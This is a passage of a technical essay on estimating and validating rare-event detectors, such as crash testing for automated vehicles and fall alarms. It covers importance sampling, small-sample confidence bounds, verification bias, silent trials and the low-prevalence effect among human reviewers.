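The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the developer makes the wrong situations common. Suppose the vehicle also crashes on one in a million trips without a cut-in, so the true crash rate is two in a million. The dangerous simulation has only about 500 trips without a cut-in, and the chance that one of them ends in a crash is 0.05%, so the estimate will almost always be about one in a million, half the true rate. If such a crash does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 2,000 in a million. Nearly every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is "unbiased", meaning that the average over many repetitions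 is correct.

Long trips make the weights even less stable, because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios at every moment. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000. Liu and Feng report that, for this reason, importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic.

#### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights under control by changing very little of the vehicles' behavior. The simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that a neural network occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous. At every other moment, the probabilities are the same in both simulations, so the ratio is 1.

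The network learns when to intervene through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost nothing in normal traffic leads to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when a crash is not realistically possible and joins up the rest. Feng and colleagues tested both methods on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The ordinary method made no progress, but the dense method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes.

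To estimate the crash rate, the team instead rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate. The table shows how many tests each method needed to get a 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate on either side. The last two rows are for a real car on a test track, reacting to simulated traffic.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
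| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Mcity test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, about one test in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because some crashes had much larger weights than others.

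The team checked the highway estimate against 234 million simulated trips in ordinary traffic. The weighted results matched those trips on the rates of different kinds of crash, their severity and the features of near misses. Nobody could run this check with a real car on a track. With only 117 tests, an estimate can look precise because a rare crash with a large weight has not yet occurred.

#### Errors in the simulator

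Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in the simulator's version of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate in the worked example is half what it should be, and running more simulated trips won't correct it. Feng and colleagues simulated only vehicles and road layout, so a crash caused by fog has zero probability in their simulator.

Later tests of Autoware, the open-source driving software that Feng and colleagues used on the tracks, show how much the result can vary. The 21 million ordinary tests in the table imply a crash rate at Mcity of about 1.4 per million tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles at Mcity for a version called Autoware.Universe, or one every 330 miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment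 of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 1,000 times the average human driver's rate. The two figures for Mcity would agree only if each of the earlier tests had covered less than a metre. The software, the route or the simulated traffic could explain the difference, and a 30% margin of error accounts for none of these because it covers only chance variation.

A simulation can reveal a fault even if it gets the rate wrong. In the later tests, the vehicle did not give way in some situations where it had the right of way, which led to several crashes. Engineers can correct this behavior without knowing how often it would happen on the road.

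*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) describes a simulator that produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km at one roundabout, close to the actual rate of 1.21. The types and severity of the crashes also matched five years of police reports. This is good evidence that the simulator is realistic for that roundabout, but the comparison required a record of real crashes, which developers usually lack. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) presents a method that corrects for differences between the vehicle under test and the simplified models of it that guide the sampling of test scenarios. This makes testing more efficient but doesn't make the surrounding traffic more realistic.

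Newer simulators learn to generate whole driving scenes from recordings. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists hallucination and drift over long simulations among the weaknesses of these simulators. The recordings also contain few crashes, so crashes may be the least realistic part of what the simulators generate. *RCG* (2025) tries to improve realism by using footage of real accidents to judge which generated situations are plausible.

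Rare-event simulation is still far off for fall alarms. A physics program can compute how a body falls, but importance sampling also needs $P(x)$, the probability of each scenario, such as an older person tripping on a rug while carrying a cup of tea. Traffic researchers can estimate the equivalent probabilities for driving from millions of recorded manoeuvres, whereas fall researchers have only a few hundred real falls.

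### Adapting a detector with a few real examples

Fine-tuning takes a classifier trained on plentiful data, such as staged falls or simulated faults, and continues its training on a few real examples. The classifier has already learned general features, so the real examples only have to adjust them. Developers often freeze some layers at first, because adjusting thousands of parameters using a handful of examples could make the classifier fit only those examples.

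In *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025) tried this with a network that predicts falls from video by tracking 33 points on the body over three seconds. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, its F1 was 89.1% two seconds before the fall. On new people, its F1 was 33.3%. The team then fine-tuned the network on one to five falls by each new person.

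| Falls used for fine-tuning | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 41.2% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 82.1% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

Four stunt actors and 15 laboratory volunteers staged all of these falls. The experiment therefore measured the gap between one performer and another, although Islam and colleagues describe the drop on new people as a gap between simulation and reality.

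The timing of the predictions is also suspicious. Real falls take an average of 0.58 seconds from loss of balance to impact, according to a study that Islam and colleagues cite. Three seconds before a trip, most people are walking normally. Yet the network predicted falls three seconds ahead with an F1 of 86.5% for people it had been trained on. It may have recognised performers preparing to fall, as Islam and colleagues suspect, or recognised the person and the setting. Fine-tuning on five falls by the same performer could have taught it more of these cues.

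Personalising a real alarm this way would also take too long. Someone who falls once in 1,000 days would need almost 14 years to provide five falls, and asking a frail person to stage them would be dangerous. Fine-tuning on falls by other people with similar health problems is more practical, and the developers of the multiple sclerosis detector did much the same.

#### From simulated bearings to real ones

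In *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025) compared fine-tuning with a method that needs no labels for the real data. They simulated vibration from healthy bearings and from bearings with three kinds of fault, then tested the classifiers on recordings from two test rigs.

A convolutional network trained only on simulated recordings classified 59.7% of the real ones correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Training only on real recordings gave 92.0%, and pre-training on simulated recordings before fine-tuning on real ones gave 92.8%. Pre-training also improved the accuracy of the two other types of network by one or two percentage points.

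Braig and colleagues used as many real recordings as simulated ones, so pre-training could help only a little. They expect a larger benefit when real data are scarcer, as they are for rare faults, but did not test this. They also split the recordings at random instead of by bearing, so data leakage may have raised the scores above 90%. The simulation itself depended on real fault data, because the team had fitted its parameters to a measured outer-ring fault.

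#### Aligning the features

The method without labels is domain-adversarial training, a form of domain adaptation. The network has three parts. The first turns a recording into features, the second predicts the fault from those features, and the third predicts whether the recording was simulated or real. Training adjusts the first part to minimise

$$L_{\text{fault}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}},$$

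where $L_{\text{fault}}$ is the loss on the fault labels, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the third part's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The minus sign makes the first part learn features that leave the third part unable to tell simulated recordings from real ones. In theory, a rule learned from simulated faults should then also work on real faults.

In the bearing study, this gave 56.7%, slightly worse than using the simulated recordings without alignment. Braig and colleagues suggest that removing the differences between simulated and real data also removed information about the faults.

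Alignment can also cause false alarms when faults are rarer in real recordings than in simulated ones. Suppose half the simulated recordings contain a fault, but only one real recording in 1,000 does. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both sets. A classifier that labels the simulated recordings perfectly will then flag half of the real ones too, and at least 49.9% of all real recordings will be false alarms. Better alignment makes this result more certain. A developer can prevent it by making faults as common in the simulated set as in the real one, but only if the real fault rate is known. The bearing study had similar proportions of faults in both sets, so this problem doesn't explain its result.

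A few labelled real events therefore seem more useful than a large amount of unlabelled data. In fall detection, a small number of real accident videos likewise improved the OmniFall network more than thousands of generated ones did.

### Pooling real events

Institutions can address absolute scarcity most directly by combining their records. No single clinic could manage the million days of wear needed to record 1,000 real falls, but ten clinics with 100 wearers each could do it in under three years. VZCrash shows how much a collection that large can help.

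Shared records of vehicle crashes also take a lot of work to make usable. California publishes reports of collisions involving automated vehicles. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 970 of them, dated 2014 to 2026, in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*. The reports mix form fields, marked diagrams and free text, so the team used a language model to turn them into a structured dataset.

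Combined records can also mislead if institutions define an event differently. American rules require companies to report automated-vehicle crashes that a human driver might never report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions and judged that only 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report. Counting only such crashes, they found that driverless Waymo vehicles had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas. If the same 22% applied to Waymo's driverless vehicles, counting every report would have made their rate look about 45% higher than the human one. They consider classifying crashes by hand unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

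Written reports are of little use for training a sensor-based alarm, because training requires the sensor signal. Collections of accident footage exist, but *RCG* describes them as typically small, with coarse labels such as the time of the crash. Better labels take a lot of work, because several people may have to review each event, as they did for VZCrash and FARSEEING.

Privacy also makes data on real events harder to collect. A recording of someone falling at home may show their face, signs of their health and the inside of their bathroom. Reducing the video to joint positions protects the person better, but it removes the furniture and walking aids that caused trouble for cameras in older people's homes. Companies have a different reason not to share detailed crash records, which can expose faults to competitors and lawyers.

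Institutions also have to agree on equipment before they start collecting data, because small-range sensors, like many of those in FARSEEING, cut off peaks that later processing can't recover. If one clinic uses such sensors and supplies most of the falls, while another uses wider-range sensors and supplies most of the ordinary days, a classifier can learn to tell the sensors apart instead of detecting falls.

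## Testing and operating a detector with few real events

Pooling records takes years, so most developers have to test a detector on the few real events they can get. Broadley and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that tested fall detectors on real falls. The median number of falls per dataset was 17.5, and two studies had only one fall.

### What a small test can show

The most precise of the thirteen rules that Bagalà and colleagues tested caught 24 of 29 real falls, or 83%. Another 29 falls would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how different the true sensitivity could reasonably be, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. If a detector catches $k$ of $n$ falls, the Wilson interval, a common choice, contains every sensitivity $s$ for which

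$$\left|\frac{k}{n}-s\right|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The right side is the largest gap that chance would usually produce if the true sensitivity were $s$. For the detector that caught 24 of 29 falls, the interval runs from 65% to 92%. For the laboratory-trained detector that caught eight of ten, it runs from 49% to 94%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 64% to 94% for the first and 44% to 97% for the second. With either method, we can't tell from the test which detector is better.

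Even a perfect score proves little if the test is small. A detector with sensitivity $s$ catches $n$ falls in a row with probability $s^n$. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, a developer needs enough falls that a detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

$$0.95^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx58.4.$$

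The test therefore needs 59 falls without a miss. The table gives the number of falls for other targets, and the days of wear needed to record them at a rate of one fall per 1,000 days.

| Sensitivity to show | Falls needed with no misses | Days of wear | Falls needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 473 |

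A hundred wearers would take about 19 months to have 59 falls and more than eight years to have 299. The FARSEEING repository held just over 300 fall recordings by 2018, according to Broadley and colleagues, so testing for 99% with 299 falls would have used nearly all of them and left almost none for training.

A good detector can also fail such a test. One with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching 59 falls in a row. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of passing has to plan a test that allows a few misses, which requires more falls.

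### The rule of three for false alarms

False alarms are much easier to test for, because every ordinary day provides evidence. If a detector gives $r$ false alarms a day on average, and they occur independently, the chance of none in $T$ days is $e^{-rT}$. This is 5% when $rT$ is about 3, so after $T$ days without a false alarm, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most $3/T$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

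If a detector runs for 90 days without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is at most one a month. Ten wearers could provide those 90 days of data in less than two weeks. If one false alarm occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about $4.7/T$, where $T$ is the total wearing time, and supporting the same claim would take 142 days of data.

The rule also works for misses. A detector that catches 59 falls without a miss has a miss rate of at most about 3/59, or 5%.

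### What these guarantees assume

Above all, these calculations assume that future events resemble the tested ones. A detector that catches all 299 staged falls in a test has shown a sensitivity of at least 99% only for staged falls. Testing on real falls from a single ward has a similar problem if the product is for people living at home.

The calculations also assume independent results, which a grouped split doesn't ensure, because one person can still contribute many falls to the test set. Suppose 59 falls come from six people, and each person falls in such a similar way each time that the detector catches either all of that person's falls or none. The test then has only six independent results. If the detector catches every fall, the test shows a sensitivity of at least 61%, rather than the 95% that 59 independent results would show.

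The detector must also stay the same. A different threshold, a software update or a new sensor can make an old result irrelevant.

### Finding the events that a detector missed

A missed fall leaves no alarm to investigate. If staff check only the alarms, they can calculate precision but not sensitivity. If they assume that no alarm means no fall, sensitivity will appear to be 100%, an error statisticians call verification bias.

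*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) shows how many falls staff records can miss. The study took place in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's and related diseases, where depth cameras were mounted on the ceilings of seven residents' rooms for 22 to 63 days. A program tracked 18 points on each resident's body and raised an alarm when the movement met its criteria for a fall. Two researchers who didn't know about the alarms or the staff's reports then reviewed 6,272 hours of video and found 74 falls by six residents. Staff had recorded only 21 of them (28.4%), while the program had caught 39 (52.7%).

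If the team had treated the staff's reports as the complete list, at least 18 of the program's 39 correct alarms would have counted as false, and its precision would have appeared to be at most 24% instead of 45%. Adding the confirmed alarms to the staff's list would have produced a different error. The combined list would have contained between 39 and 60 falls, depending on the overlap, so the program's sensitivity would have appeared to be between 65% and 100%.

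The unreported falls may have been less serious on average, since Kamo and colleagues suggest that some residents had recovered before staff arrived. A detector that misses such falls does less harm than its sensitivity implies. The video record was also slightly incomplete, because the team excluded one fall outside the camera's view, though from the resident's point of view it was surely a miss.

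The developers updated the program after the first four residents. Sensitivity rose from 40% to 68% with the remaining residents, but false alarms also rose from roughly 0.12 to 0.22 per day. Different people took part in the two phases, so the update may not explain either change. These residents fell about once per 3.5 days of recording. At the same overall false alarm rate, someone who falls once in 1,000 days would get about 180 false alarms per fall.

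Few studies have a record this good. Of the 18 studies in Broadley and colleagues' review that analysed recordings afterwards, ten did not explain how they had identified the falls. Others relied on reports from staff or from the people who fell, some of whom may have had poor memories. Experts can check a reported fall against the sensor signal, but they may reject a real fall because its signal looks unusual. If so, the test will leave out the falls that a detector is most likely to miss.

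#### Two incomplete records

Two independent records can help estimate how many falls neither contains. Suppose staff report 20 falls, a detector catches 40, and ten falls are in both records. The detector caught half of the falls that staff reported. If it also caught half of the others, there were 80 falls in total, and 30 of them are in neither record.

This estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same falls. A resident who slides quietly to the floor and gets up again may not set off an alarm or attract attention. The method is still better than assuming the two records together are complete.

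#### Reviewing periods without alarms

A developer can also have people review a random sample of the recordings in which the detector raised no alarm. Suppose a detector catches 40 falls, and reviewers watch 5% of the hours without alarms and find two more. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 40 missed falls and a sensitivity of 50%. But finding two falls is compatible with about five to 144 missed falls, so sensitivity could be between 22% and 89%. If the reviewers found none, there could still be up to 60 missed falls, by the rule of three.

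When events are very rare, checking for missed ones requires a very large random sample. In the test of crash detectors on 735,000 driving events, the team reviewed only the 1,000 that its models scored highest. To show with 95% confidence that the rest contained fewer than 20 crashes, the team would have had to review about 100,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no crashes.

Reviewers can review fewer cases by sampling more heavily just below the detector's threshold and weighting each missed event they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. As in importance sampling, which uses the same correction, one heavily weighted event can distort the estimate.

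### Running a detector without acting on it

In a silent trial, a detector runs on live data in its intended setting, but its output is hidden from the people who would act on it. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEP* that this can expose failures that do not show up in stored data, such as a measurement that arrives too late to use. The model must stay unchanged during the trial.

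*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how this step prevented a failure. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. It labelled every kidney as needing surgery, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

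The team first suspected the change in patients, since the new ones were younger and more of them had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the area to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial, though its specificity was only 54%.

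A silent trial of a fall alarm, in which nobody responds to the detector, would be good for finding faults and measuring false alarms but poor for measuring sensitivity. Fifty people wearing the sensor for 60 days would provide 3,000 days of ordinary life but only about three falls. The wearers would also need another way to get help if they fell.

Campanella and colleagues report that a scoping review found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. According to the abstract of *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, most reported standard performance measures, but far fewer checked the model's output against what had happened to patients on site. A trial without that check shows that the software runs, but may not address verification bias. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal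 guidelines exist and that one of the review's researchers wants silent trials to be mandatory.

Silent trials also can't show whether people respond well to an alarm. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends a separate comparative study to measure the benefits and the unnecessary work that result from acting on a model's output.

### Detectors that fail in different ways

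A small test can't rule out a high miss rate, so it makes sense to plan for misses. One option is to add a second detector and respond if either raises an alarm. If each detector misses 20% of falls and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%.

Two fall detectors are unlikely to miss falls independently if both use acceleration. Suppose 15% of falls are so soft that neither detector can catch them, and the remaining misses are independent. The pair then misses 15.3% of falls, so the second detector barely helps, and it adds its own false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

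A second detector is more useful if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. A wearable sensor can detect falls wherever the person goes, but only if they remember to put it on. Broadley and colleagues had wear-time figures from three studies, in which people wore the device for an average of 8.1, 14.2 and 24 hours a day. If falls were spread evenly over the day, a sensor that caught 90% of falls during 14.2 hours of wear would catch only 53% of all falls. A bedroom camera could cover the night, when the sensor may be charging, and the sensor could cover places without a camera, such as the garden.

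Simple physical rules can supplement a fall detector. For example, a home system could check on anyone who has left the bedroom in the morning but then not moved for two hours. This rule needs no examples of falls, and it could find someone on the floor even if they went down gently. It would respond late and miss anyone who kept moving while unable to get up, so it could not replace the detector.

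Rules seem safer for adding alarms than for cancelling them, because extra conditions made several of the older fall detectors miss real falls. A simple rule is also a useful baseline for judging a complicated model. For example, the peak acceleration rule beat the network trained on 200 crashes.

### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

A detector can also abstain, passing a doubtful case to someone else. Suppose a remote operator can watch a short clip before anyone sends a carer. If the operator is always right, a review is the cheapest choice when the probability of a fall, $p$, satisfies

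$$\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}<p<1-\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{false}}}.$$

A review has the same average loss as raising no alarm at the lower limit, and the same average loss as raising an immediate alarm at the upper limit.

Suppose a missed fall has a weight of 1,000, a carer's wasted trip 1 and a review 0.1. The operator should then review every case with a fall probability between 0.01% and 90%. Without an operator, the detector would raise no alarm below 0.1%. Because a review has less weight than a wasted trip, adding an operator lets a developer lower the threshold to a tenth, which should catch some of the softer falls.

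The detector should also abstain when it has no usable data. A blocked camera or a flat battery produces no alarms, so the system should report the fault to keep people from assuming that there is no danger. An unfamiliar signal can still get a confident score, so uncertainty about $p$ matters as well as its value.

### Human reviewers and the prevalence effect

The formula above holds only if the reviewer never misses a fall. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an artificial baggage-screening task from 2005 in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

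Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

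The laboratory differed from the clinic in setting as well as prevalence, because nobody could die from a miss in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven could be detected.

Later research supports the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Raising the threshold in this way makes sense if the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but not if a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

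The average effect may be exaggerated, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, so an operator who hears about each wasted trip might become more reluctant to send a carer.

Most of these experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and rarer targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

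The prevalence a reviewer sees is the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are real. In the Japanese care home this was about 45%, so reviewers there would have seen falls often enough to avoid most of the effect. If one alarm in 234 is real, as in the earlier example of a probe for AI misbehaviour, reviewers are likely to miss many more of the real events. If a detector catches 80% of events and a reviewer misses 30% of those, the two together catch 56%. This loss can occur even if the reviewer opens every alarm, so it is separate from alarm fatigue.

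The reviewer's miss rate also affects when to ask for a review. With the costs used above, a reviewer who misses 30% of falls is worth consulting only when the probability of a fall is between about 0.014% and 0.3%. Above 0.3%, sending a carer at once has a lower expected cost. But among cases below 0.3%, real falls are so rare that the reviewer may miss more than 30% of them.

#### Can training or a second reviewer help?

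Several remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Making people wait before answering did not remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed. Kunar and colleagues list it among the methods that work, while Becker and colleagues call the results less conclusive and warn that it may cost too much.

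In one of their experiments, Kunar and colleagues gave false feedback to volunteers without medical training, telling them that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, though professional reviewers presumably already know the task is important.

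Planting known targets seems more promising. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the other targets when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and pointed it out after each answer. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airport screeners already work with a similar system, which projects images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

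In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and how much planting helped them find each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Planting recordings of hard falls might therefore do little to help an operator notice soft ones. Planting may also be no better than adding a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

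Organisers can also use planted cases to measure how often reviewers miss real events, as Evans and colleagues suggest for breast screening. The correct answer for each case is already known, so nobody has to wait for a new event. For a fall alarm, the organisers could add old recordings of real falls to the operator's queue. The recordings would need to be varied, because an operator who saw the same 20 falls every month would soon recognise them.
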